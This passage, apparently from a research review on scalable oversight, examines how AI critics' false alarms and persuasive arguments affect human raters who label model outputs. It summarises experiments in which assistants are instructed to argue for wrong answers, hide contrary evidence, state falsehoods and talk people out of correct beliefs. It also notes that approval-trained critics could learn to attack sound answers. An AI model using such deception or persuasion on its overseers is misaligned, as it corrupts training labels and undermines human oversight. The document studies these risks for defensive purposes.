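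Over six months the evaluators made 2.5 million checks and reported 140,000 failures. A second model judge failed to confirm 94% of them. That leaves about 8,400 confirmed failures, though disagreement between two models doesn't prove the first one wrong. A false-alarm rate of 1% on 2.5 million checks would produce about 25,000 false flags, about three times as many. Rohlfs and colleagues conclude that in a mature system, where real failures are rare, false alarms outnumber them even at a 1% rate. The rate can also rise suddenly. When a vendor upgraded one judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to spend time confirming that the answers had not become worse.

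The team made three changes. It ran many of the judges up to five times on the same answer and sent the answer to the main queue only if every run failed it. It chose the judge model separately for each evaluator. It softened the instructions, telling some judges to pass anything that was a matter of opinion, or to ignore a single local fault. For example, an evaluator for excessive praise had failed any answer with three praising phrases close together, even if the answer also gave specific corrections. Under the new instructions, the number of phrases alone was no longer enough to fail an answer.

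On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The new evaluators also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of severe failures. These results probably overstate the improvement, because the team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases and used different methods to check the flags before and after. The severe cases were deliberately unambiguous, so catching them is little evidence that the evaluators can catch moderate flaws.

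Not all of this applies to critics that assist raters. If three runs were independent and each caught 80% of flaws, all three would catch only 51% of them, so requiring unanimity could hide many real problems. Repeated runs of one model also tend to share the same misreadings, which limits how many false alarms this requirement removes. And a critic of code can't ignore a single local fault, because one wrong line can break a program.

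### False-alarm fatigue

Code review offers some evidence on whether false alarms make people dismiss later warnings that are correct. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee called the first versions of a review bot "super noisy" and so expected people to ignore it. Another stopped a bot from posting automatically after colleagues complained. Of those surveyed, 42% said they saw nitpicking AI comments at least half the time, and 35% said they saw inaccurate ones that often.

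Yet only 4% said they mostly ignored AI comments, and 89% said they had checked whether comments were valid. People may overstate how carefully they check, but the survey doesn't suggest that most developers have stopped reading the comments. The survey covered current habits, so it can't show whether developers read a comment less carefully right after dismissing ten false alarms.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid comments from human reviewers led to a code change, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments from AI tools, depending on the tool. Because the comparison covers only valid comments, false ones can't directly explain the gap. Developers may have learned to distrust the tools, but the AI comments may also have been less important or less specific.

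OpenAI's later code reviewer did much better. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a noisy tool. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This fits the idea that people pay more attention to a selective critic, but the reviewer was also a newer model with access to the whole codebase, and developers sometimes follow bad advice.

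Warnings don't always cause fatigue, and Rohlfs and colleagues cite research which found that product warnings can make people more vigilant. None of these studies varied the false-alarm rate while keeping everything else the same, so fatigue is a plausible risk, but its size is unknown. A developer could measure it by giving two groups of raters the same true critiques, mixed with few false ones for one group and many for the other, and comparing how often each group accepts the true ones.

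### Weighing the two errors

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for when a finding is worth showing. Let P be the probability that the finding is right, S the loss it prevents if it is right, V the effort of checking it, and F the damage from a false alarm. The expected benefit is P × S − V − (1 − P) × F, which is positive when P is greater than (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose a true finding saves the equivalent of 20 minutes of expert work, checking a flag takes 3 minutes, and a false alarm does damage equivalent to 5 minutes of work. A flag is then worth showing if its chance of being right is above 8/25, or 32%. The example critic's flags meet that threshold when a tenth of answers are flawed, since 37% of them are right. If only a hundredth of answers are flawed, 5% of the flags are right, and a true finding would have to save about 150 minutes for them to be worth showing.

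S should count only flaws that raters would otherwise have missed. F should include the harm from a wrong label and any loss of trust in later critiques. V varies most with the task. A rater who can't check a claim has to accept or reject it based on how much they trust the critic, so a false alarm is more likely to become a wrong label.

Researchers weigh missed errors and false alarms differently because their systems do different jobs. Shen and colleagues argue that when a reviewer decides whether code goes into a product, accepting a wrong patch is usually worse than rejecting a correct one. Rohlfs and colleagues put more weight on false alarms because their evaluators work behind other safeguards and use up scarce analyst time. They say their unanimity rule would be wrong for a system that has to block harmful content immediately.

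Trębacz and colleagues likewise favor few false alarms when people read the reviews, and a high catch rate when automated checks score a model's code during training. A critic for raters combines features of both uses, since people read its critiques and their labels train a policy. It should favor catching more flaws when a missed flaw would be dangerous and raters can test the claim quickly, as with a security bug they can reproduce. It should favor avoiding false alarms when flaws are rare or minor, or when raters can't check the critique. If a flaw would be both dangerous and hard to check, neither approach is safe for an ordinary rater, and the claim should go to an expert.

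Developers can sometimes reduce both errors at once by improving the critic. In the Django study, raising Opus 5.5 from low to medium effort increased its catches from 18 to 29 of the 55 wrong patches, with two false alarms at each setting. This roughly doubled the cost of a review, to about nine cents. With the same change, Haiku 5.5 caught eight more wrong patches but raised five more false alarms. A developer should therefore remeasure both error rates after changing the critic's effort, and re-estimate the share of flawed answers whenever the policy changes.

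## What raters do with an honest but mistaken critique

A critic's error rates determine how often raters see a wrong critique, but the number of wrong labels also depends on how often raters believe it. To measure this, researchers have people judge the same items with and without assistance. In the experiments below, the assistant makes honest mistakes, or the experimenters plant errors that imitate them.

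### Measuring the response

AI assistance can raise average accuracy even when it regularly leads people to abandon correct judgments, so researchers need to look separately at cases where the assistance was right and cases where it was wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, compared people's readings of medical images before and after AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained about as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback (9.6). At these rates, the AI would raise students' average accuracy as long as it was right more than 42% of the time, since 9.6 / (13.0 + 9.6) = 42%.

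Asking raters for a verdict before and after they see the critique shows which judgments changed. A second look can change a judgment even without help, so this test needs a comparison group that looks again without a critique. Raters may also defend a verdict once they have recorded it. Some researchers instead have each person judge the same items twice, weeks apart, once with assistance and once without. Others have different people judge the items with and without assistance, which removes any effect of memory but shows only the overall difference between the groups.

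### More flaws found, lower ratings

Saunders and colleagues had raters list the flaws in summaries and score each summary from 1 to 7. One group worked unassisted, while the other could adopt a model's critiques with a click. Assisted raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. They criticized 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted raters, and gave a lower average score (4.9 versus 5.6).

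The lower scores could mean that raters noticed more real flaws, or that they accepted bad critiques. To tell these apart, Saunders and colleagues ran a check on summaries whose human writers had each deliberately hidden a flaw. The writers described the flaws, then judged whether the raters had found them and whether the raters' other critiques were valid.

Assisted raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted raters. The writers considered 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted raters'. The similar validity rates are good evidence that the extra critiques were not mostly invalid.

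Assisted raters still recorded more invalid critiques than unassisted raters. They recorded 0.96 valid critiques per summary, compared with 0.62 for unassisted raters. Dividing these figures by the valid shares gives totals of about 1.35 and 0.85 critiques per summary, of which about 0.39 and 0.23 were invalid. Roughly a third of the additional critiques were invalid.

The check also can't show whether raters who believe a mistaken critique mark down sound answers, because every summary in it contained a planted flaw. It doesn't explain why scores fell on the model's own summaries either, since those had no answer key. Saunders and colleagues add that some critiques from assisted raters were unimportant or nitpicking, so even a valid critique may have lowered a score too much.

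Ratings of translations fell similarly. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had professional translators mark errors in German translations and score them out of 100. When a GPT-4 system had already marked suspected errors, the translators' final annotations contained 1.63 errors per passage instead of 0.45, and the average score was 76.7 instead of 81.8. The researchers deliberately chose a system that marks too much, because people can delete a false mark faster than they can find a missed error. They suggest that the marks drew the translators' attention to the negative aspects of each translation. The lower scores alone don't show which group's ratings were more accurate.

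The translators became somewhat warier after the system made obvious mistakes. The researchers inserted nonsense into some translations and left it unmarked, as if the system had missed it. Translators accepted 84% of the system's marks in the document just before such a passage and 73% in the document just after it.

### Following a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues tested how well people judge a model's answers when they know it is usually, but not always, right. In their first study, 192 people each received four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They answered each question, discussed it with a GPT-3.5 model and then answered it again. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

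People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers. The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and people got 72 of those right. But they also rejected about 100 of its 576 correct answers, which more than cancelled that gain.

They still gave the wrong final answer to 63% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with about 18% of the rest. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. So people could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but they usually became more confident in the wrong ones too.

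Half of the participants first read two arguments from the model, one for each option. This made them less inclined to adopt the model's answer, and they did better than the others on questions the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically reliable in the planned test. The result for questions the model got wrong comes from an exploratory analysis with only one such question per person, so it needs confirmation.

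### How people caught the model's errors

Recchia and colleagues examined all 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so there was no error left to catch. Another 12 involved slips, an outside source, prior knowledge or no useful information. In the remaining 40, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways, or both.

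The instructions suggested several ways to do this. People could ask for specific facts before asking for an answer, ask the model to explain its reasoning in detail, or present each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between. If the model calls both options true, at least one of those replies must be wrong.

Forty successes out of 192 opportunities is about one in five, a rate that raters may find harder to match. With only two options, doubting the model's answer is enough to identify the right one, but a rater who doubts a critique still has to decide how good the answer it critiques is. Raters who see only a finished critique also can't question the critic. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model whose errors are consistent with one another.

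### When checking strengthens a wrong belief

For their second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. Participants read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Participants recorded their confidence before reading the answer, after reading it and after checking it.

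Online research made people more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. This happened even among participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Overall, people moved less toward wrong answers than toward right ones, so the checking had some use.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the model's conclusion whenever they confirmed any of its claims. In one question, for example, people had to choose which of two Lojban sentences correctly translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 explained the opening words and then compared the verbs. Both sentences had the same opening, so checking that explanation could not show which one was right, but it could still make the model seem trustworthy.

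A rater can check a critique in the same unhelpful way. Suppose the critic makes the shared-list complaint about the correct version of the Python code. A rater who looks up the complaint may find the old bug report and trust the complaint more, even though the report is about list multiplication, which this code doesn't use.

Half of the freelancers also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. The quality of the research questions may partly explain this, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help a non-expert. Ten more people, who researched the original questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, also scored 73%. Two of them beat all 106 assisted participants, and two did worse than 98% of them. This group was too small to show that the model's answers had no value, and the researchers had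 not assigned people to it at random.

### When a correct answer is flagged

In both of these studies, the model mistakenly endorsed a wrong answer. With a false alarm, the rater may already think, correctly, that the answer is fine, and has to maintain that view against a specific objection. There is little direct evidence on how false alarms affect ratings of AI answers. None of the experiments discussed here gave raters written critiques of AI answers known to be correct and measured how often the raters marked those answers down. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques kept some of its invented problems, but they were writing critiques, not rating answers.

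The closest test comes from translation. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had professional translators review a list of errors marked in a translation. The researchers had added false marks by picking one or two random words that none of three earlier raters had marked and labeling them as a major error. They expected reviewers to remove nearly all of these marks, but reviewers kept 12.8% of them unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 24.8% in English–German ones. One common scoring rule, which Zouhar and colleagues describe, subtracts five points for a major error and one for a minor error, so one of these false marks lowers a translation's score as much as five real minor errors.

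These marks should have been easy to reject because they fell on random words and came with no explanation. A critic's false alarms are usually more plausible, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* warns that models can support wrong decisions with persuasive explanations. Raters might therefore accept written false alarms more often, although an explanation also gives them something specific to check. The false marks in this study may still have seemed credible because they were mixed with genuine errors that another translator had found, and reviewers did not know where any of the marks came from.

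Recording their own verdict first may partly protect raters from a mistaken critique. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had 12 experts score teaching videos alone, then showed them an AI judge's scores and reasons, with some of the scores altered by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts clearly disagreed with only 40% of the overly harsh scores and 51% of the overly generous ones. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings on the altered items, and 17% of those revisions moved toward the false score, or about 11 of the 312 ratings.

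Even when the experts failed to object to a false score, they seldom adopted it. They had been warned to verify the AI's scores, and the researchers had left out errors that required knowledge from outside the video to spot. The experts also revised only 17% of their ratings when the AI was right. If raters change their first ratings this rarely, a good critic can't improve many labels either.

### Evidence from medicine, news and code

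Medical imaging offers clearer evidence that false flags can overturn correct judgments. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with an AI system that marks suspected aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). The system placed a false flag on half of the scans.

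Without the AI, the three least experienced readers rated an aneurysm "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 cases where the AI's flag was false. With the AI, they did so in only 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced readers gave the "certainly not present" rating in 19 of 30 cases both with and without the AI. The AI also helped the inexperienced readers find every true aneurysm, compared with only 69% without it.

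The set-up may have encouraged readers to trust the AI, because they looked at its marks first and had already seen five correct examples. Two radiologists also said they would feel obliged to follow up a flag for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. A rater whose work is audited might likewise find it safer to accept an objection than to overrule it.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, measured the effects of both false alarms and missed abnormalities. Without AI, radiologists wrongly reported an abnormality on 51.4% of normal X-rays. When the AI falsely reported one, this rose to between 80.5% and 86.0%, depending on the experimental condition, which eliminated about three in five or more of their correct "normal" readings. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, the share of abnormalities that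 radiologists missed rose from 2.7% to between 20.7% and 33.0%. The normal images were probably hard, since radiologists misread about half of them even without AI, so false alarms might do less damage on easier ones.

False alarms can also change how people judge written claims. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized experiment in which people saw a language model's fact checks of political headlines. When the model wrongly labeled a true headline as false, people believed it less. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its fact checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Participants judged news rather than AI answers, but they made the same error as a rater who marks down a correct answer because of a false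 critique.

Code review is closer to the work of AI raters, but the evidence on false alarms is weaker. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed programs with planted problems, sometimes starting from a ChatGPT review. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, so they were willing to accept its comments, but the figure does not show how many of the accepted comments were false. Developers who started from an automated review mostly focused on the places it flagged. With ChatGPT's help, they found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. A false alarm may therefore also draw attention away from a real problem elsewhere.

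However, people don't always accept a negative verdict. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true, and showed them verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector. When the detector rated an account as a lie, participants' ratings were on average 19 points closer to "truthful" than the detector's on a 100-point scale. When it rated an account as true, their ratings were only 5 points closer to "lie". The gap for lie verdicts was larger when the detector's stated confidence was higher.

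This resistance did not make people more accurate. When the detector was right 89% of the time, people who saw its verdicts were worse at telling lies from truth than the detector alone. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to accuse someone of lying. A rater who marks down an AI answer isn't accusing anyone, so raters may resist a critic less.

### Differences between raters

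Some raters are far more easily misled than others. In the English–German group that Riley and colleagues tested, the median rater kept 13.5% of the false marks, but one rater kept 78.8%. Planting ten false marks would usually be enough to tell two such raters apart. If each decision is independent, a cutoff of five marks kept would misclassify either rater less than 1% of the time.

Expertise reduces the influence of wrong advice but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures don't show how accurate the readers were without suggestions, so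 part of each drop may reflect the loss of good advice.

Attitudes toward AI also affect which errors people make. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) asked people to check AI annotations of tables of emissions data. People with more negative views of AI changed more correct annotations but left fewer wrong ones in place, and were more accurate overall. This advantage would probably shrink with a more accurate AI, because suspicious people would have more correct annotations to spoil and fewer errors to catch. The accuracy of the AI's annotations in the first three tables had no effect on how people handled the next seven, so a few good or bad examples at the start may not change a rater's habits.

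The effort required to disagree also matters. In the same study, people who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected an annotation made fewer corrections. They wrongly changed fewer correct annotations but left more wrong ones in place. A rating form that requires a written reason for dismissing a critique, but not for accepting it, could similarly lead raters to accept more false alarms.

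## Experiments with deliberately dishonest assistants

An honest critic makes mistakes when it lacks knowledge and has no reason to hide them, but a dishonest one could leave out whatever would expose a false complaint. Researchers run stress tests to see how bad the labels might get. They instruct an assistant to argue for wrong answers, then measure how often people believe it and whether they notice the deception. If few people are fooled, that may just be because the assistant was bad at lying.

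### Hidden evidence

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used consultancy, in which one assistant, the consultant, argues to a judge for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The questions were about science-fiction stories. The consultant could read the whole story, while the judge saw only the short quotations that the consultant chose to reveal, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could question the consultant for as many rounds as they liked, but each round slightly lowered their score. Nineteen people, most of them college debaters, took turns in the roles, so the judges knew to expect lies. They also learned the correct answer after every session.

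Even so, dishonest human consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time. Judges were right in 74% of the 96 sessions overall. If half the sessions had honest consultants, judges were right in about 88% of those. Only about 48 sessions would then have had dishonest consultants, so the 40% could be off by about 14 points in either direction.

Deceived judges were often confident in their wrong answers. Each judge gave a probability for each answer, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct one, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped immediately and gave both answers 50% would score −1. With human consultants, judges averaged −1.24, and the penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of that. Overconfidence can easily produce such a score. A judge who is right 74% of the time but always 90% sure would average about −0.98 before the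 penalty, barely better than the −1 for answering 50% every time. A developer who keeps only the labels raters feel sure about may therefore keep many of the wrong ones.

GPT-4 was much worse at lying than the debaters. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could recognize a badly executed lie, but could never be sure the model was honest when they caught no lie. They add that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it bad at this role, so the 87% is weak evidence about later models.

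For comparison, judges were right 84% of the time when two people argued opposite sides in a debate. An opponent can quote the passage that a lone consultant leaves out. In 52% of the wrong judgments in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same collection of stories but made the consultants more persuasive. For each turn, a model wrote several arguments, up to 32 in some versions, and a second model picked the one most likely to win over a judge. As the consultants won more often, the accuracy of a model judge fell. The selection helped consultants more when they were wrong, perhaps because they already argued well for correct answers. Suppose it raises their success from 85% to 90% when they are right and from 40% to 55%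 when they are wrong. The judge's accuracy then drops from 72.5% to 67.5%. (These numbers are invented.)

This result matters for critics because training critics on raters' opinions also rewards whatever persuades the raters. There is less evidence from human judges, but it is consistent with this result. Consultants built on weaker models persuaded people less, and people's accuracy depended less on whether the consultant was right.

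People judging the strongest consultants were right 78% of the time, against 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. An assistant that lied half the time was still better than none, probably because even a lying one had to supply some genuine quotations. To find out why judges failed, the researchers read every case in which a person chose the wrong answer. A judgment could have several causes, but in 74% of the wrong consultancy judgments, the judge couldn't get key evidence from the consultant. The judge went along with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence in only 14%. Khan and colleagues explain that when no contrary quotation appears, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding one. Telling raters to be more skeptical would not solve this problem, because they still wouldn't have the missing passage.

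Pooling several people's judgments of the same question improved accuracy, but this doesn't show that a majority vote protects against a dishonest critic. The researchers assigned the consultant's side separately for each judge, so a pool could include people who had heard the case for each answer, whereas raters who share one critic all read the same case. When a model judge voted repeatedly on a single consultancy transcript, its accuracy fell slightly.

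### An adviser with a record of being wrong

The judges in those experiments knew they might be lied to. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people can work out from experience that an assistant is misleading them. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", usually a language model, and answered those five again. The researchers told participants that the advisor might not always be correct, but not that it had been instructed to argue for a particular answer.

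In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the correct answer four times, twice or never, depending on the group. In the fifth and final conversation, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows the share of participants who then switched answers.

| Experiment and adviser | Average confidence before the final conversation | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
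|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | 95% | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | 95% | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | 95% | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | 95% | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
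| 4: another participant | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. This taught them to partly discount the adviser that was always wrong, but it still won 61% of the final conversations.

That figure depends partly on which questions the researchers chose for each participant. The first four were ones the participant had answered very confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly, so that feedback on them would make a strong impression. The final question was one the participant was unsure about. Because people give up a weakly held answer more easily, the always-wrong adviser was more persuasive in the final conversation than in the fourth, where it won over only 35% of those it disagreed with.

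Some people would have switched by chance anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate this share as (1 − c) / 2, where c is the participant's first confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula assumes that people who are certain never switch and that those who are guessing switch half the time. With an average confidence of 21%, the baseline is about 40%, so the always-wrong adviser's 61% switch rate is roughly 21 points above chance. The baseline is an assumption because no group answered the questions again without advice.

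Not all of those switches were errors. In Experiments 1, 2 and 4, the adviser's final answer was correct about half the time, regardless of its record. Participants in Experiment 1 were right on 51% of the final questions before the conversation and 47% after it, so the advice changed many answers without improving accuracy on average. Advisers that had always been right won 96% of the final conversations in which they argued for a false answer.

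Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. The adviser's record now made no difference, and success rates were 90%, 88% and 89%. Most rating work resembles this experiment, because raters seldom find out whether a critique was right unless the developer mixes in items with known answers.

### Talking people out of a correct answer

Of the four experiments, Experiment 3 is the closest to a critic attacking a correct answer. For each of the 420 students, the final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong option. Average confidence was 95%, so the chance baseline was only about 3%, but 42% of students across the conversation groups abandoned their correct answer.

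The researchers randomly assigned feedback this time, and it still had an effect. Among participants who received feedback, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 67%, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. That 21% is still far above the baseline, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 48% and the always-right one persuaded 38%, a gap that chance could explain.

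Some participants got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The hint named an answer without giving reasons, and only 17% followed it on the final question. Much of the adviser's influence therefore came from its arguments, which is worrying because critiques also consist of arguments.

Participants without feedback could partly tell good arguments from bad ones. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the adviser persuaded 81% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet people who had rejected several false claims trusted the adviser no less in the final conversation. A rater who suspects that a critique was a false alarm may therefore keep trusting the critic's later warnings until someone confirms the suspicion. But five short conversations can't show whether this holds over months of work.

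In Experiment 4, GPT-5 or another participant played the adviser, and everyone received feedback. GPT-5 won 83% of its conversations overall, and the human advisers won 65% of theirs. GPT-5 also won 83% of the first conversations, before it had any record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and that bad experiences lower it more than good ones raise it. A new critic might therefore influence raters most before anyone has established how reliable it is.

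Human advisers were much less convincing when they argued for false answers than for true ones (33% against 65%). For GPT-5 the gap was smaller (63% against 78%) and statistically uncertain. In 677 conversations with AI advisers, pooled across the experiments, people who were 50% confident in their own answer were about equally easy to move toward the truth and away from it. At 90% confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 points. But even people who were 90% confident and correct gave up their answer about 60% of the time.

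Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no harder to mislead about it. Those who reported enjoying effortful thinking were somewhat harder to mislead. Most participants were students with no financial reason to be accurate, so professional raters may do better. Still, these results do not support the idea that subject knowledge alone protects people.

### Mistake or deception?

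After Experiment 1, participants who had used the always-wrong adviser recognized that it was often wrong but could not tell why. On a seven-point scale, they rated it about equally likely that the adviser had made errors (5.7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9), which was the true explanation. The two ratings were also nearly equal in the other two groups. In Experiment 3, participants without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as more deceptive but followed it just as often.

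Whether a critic is deceptive or merely mistaken matters to whoever runs a rating programme, because a deceptive critic's test record is a poor guide to its behavior in real use. Raters who report only that a critique "was wrong" won't alert anyone to the difference.

When AI advisers defended a false answer, they made an outright false statement in 94% of conversations, compared with 7% when they defended a true one. They almost never relied on misleading statements alone. Raters could have caught many of these lies by looking up the claims, but participants were not allowed to consult outside sources. The dishonest consultants in the story experiments were harder to expose this way because their quotations were genuine and they deceived by omission.

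Newer models also seem to defend false answers more reliably. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. On the questions used in Experiment 4, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the earlier conversations where it was assigned a false answer, and GPT-5 had conceded in none. Both models are now old, so these tests may understate what a current model could do.

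### Letting the assistant choose its side

Real assistants aren't assigned a side at random. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) calls assigned-side consultancy a weak baseline because it makes the consultant wrong half the time. Random assignment also makes it hard to translate the results into label errors. In the first story experiment, judges rejected about 12% of honest arguments and accepted 40% of dishonest ones. If a critic lied in only 5% of cases and raters made errors at those same rates, they would err in 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 12% = 13.4% of cases, mostly by rejecting honest advice.

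But raters would probably behave differently, because people who know that an assistant is usually right have less reason to doubt it. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, where the model chose its own answers, people were wrong on 63% of the questions it got wrong. Comparing this with 40% is only suggestive, since the tasks were different and the model's errors were honest. Still, the coin toss may overstate how often an assistant gives misleading advice and understate how often people accept that advice.

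Making half the sessions dishonest also reduces the number of sessions an experiment needs. With 96 sessions, about 48 are dishonest. At a rate of 5%, getting 48 would take about 960 sessions.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposes an alternative in which the assistant chooses which answer to argue for. During training, a judge rates how convincing the argument is, and that rating is the assistant's reward. For new questions, the developer adopts whatever answer the assistant picks. Roger argues that this can work even if the assistant is trying to mislead, provided the truth is easier to argue for. If the best argument for the correct answer would convince 80% of judges and the best one for the wrong answer 70%, an assistant trained to convince gets a higher reward by telling the truth. If those percentages were reversed, the same training would teach it to argue for the wrong answer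 every time.

The outcome depends on which case is more common. A commenter on the post objects that without an opponent, nothing guarantees that truth has the advantage. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. The pooled results from Jones and colleagues give this objection some support, because true answers had almost no advantage when people were unsure, which is when they most need help.

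Kenton and colleagues approximated open consultancy, with models as judges, by selecting the consultancies in which the consultant was assigned the answer it gave when asked directly. The consultant was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. A judge in that situation cannot improve on the consultant's accuracy. If a consultant is right 84% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its arguments whether they are right or wrong, the judge is right 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10 = 77% of the time, which is worse than copying the consultant.

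Judges also did worse when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer it argued for than when it had been assigned one. The researchers suggest that a consultant mostly chooses wrong answers on hard questions, where its judge is weak too. They prompted their consultants but did not train them to persuade. In an online discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger points out that the results therefore don't show whether honesty is the best strategy for an assistant rewarded in training for being convincing.

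A critic trained on raters' approval resembles an open consultant because it chooses whether to attack or endorse an answer. If raters prefer detailed complaints to reports that nothing is wrong, this training could teach the critic to attack sound answers even if no one instructs it to lie.

### From defending an answer to attacking one

In most of these experiments the assistant argued for an answer, whereas a critic finds fault with one. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) combined the two in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*. They asked models to explain why a wrong answer to a common-sense question was definitely correct and why each other option was wrong, so every explanation included a short attack on the correct answer. Crowd workers rated how convincing the wrong answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rating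 rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for explanations by GPT-4, but by only about 0.1 for two other models.

The workers also gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. A second model checked these explanations for persuasion tactics and found selective evidence in 79% of them and comparisons framed to favor the wrong answer in 90%. One typical tactic was to change the question slightly, so that a correct answer seemed to miss the point. A dishonest critic could do the same by faulting an answer for leaving out something the user never asked for. However, the researchers had picked wrong answers that were nearly as good as the correct ones, and they did not ask workers to choose between the two. The ratings show that the explanations made wrong answers more convincing, but not how many people would have changed their verdict.

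A critic's task is easier than a consultant's in one respect. The critic only has to create enough doubt for the rater to take off a point or two, without proposing anything better, while the consultant in the two-option experiments had to make a specific false answer believable.

In other respects the critic's task is harder. A critique usually points to a particular line or claim, which the rater can check. The critic also can't adjust its case to the rater's replies. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with an adviser's success, and a critique of a model's answer leaves little room for it. But the lack of conversation may not weaken a dishonest critic much. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between judges who questioned the consultant themselves and judges who read a finished transcript.

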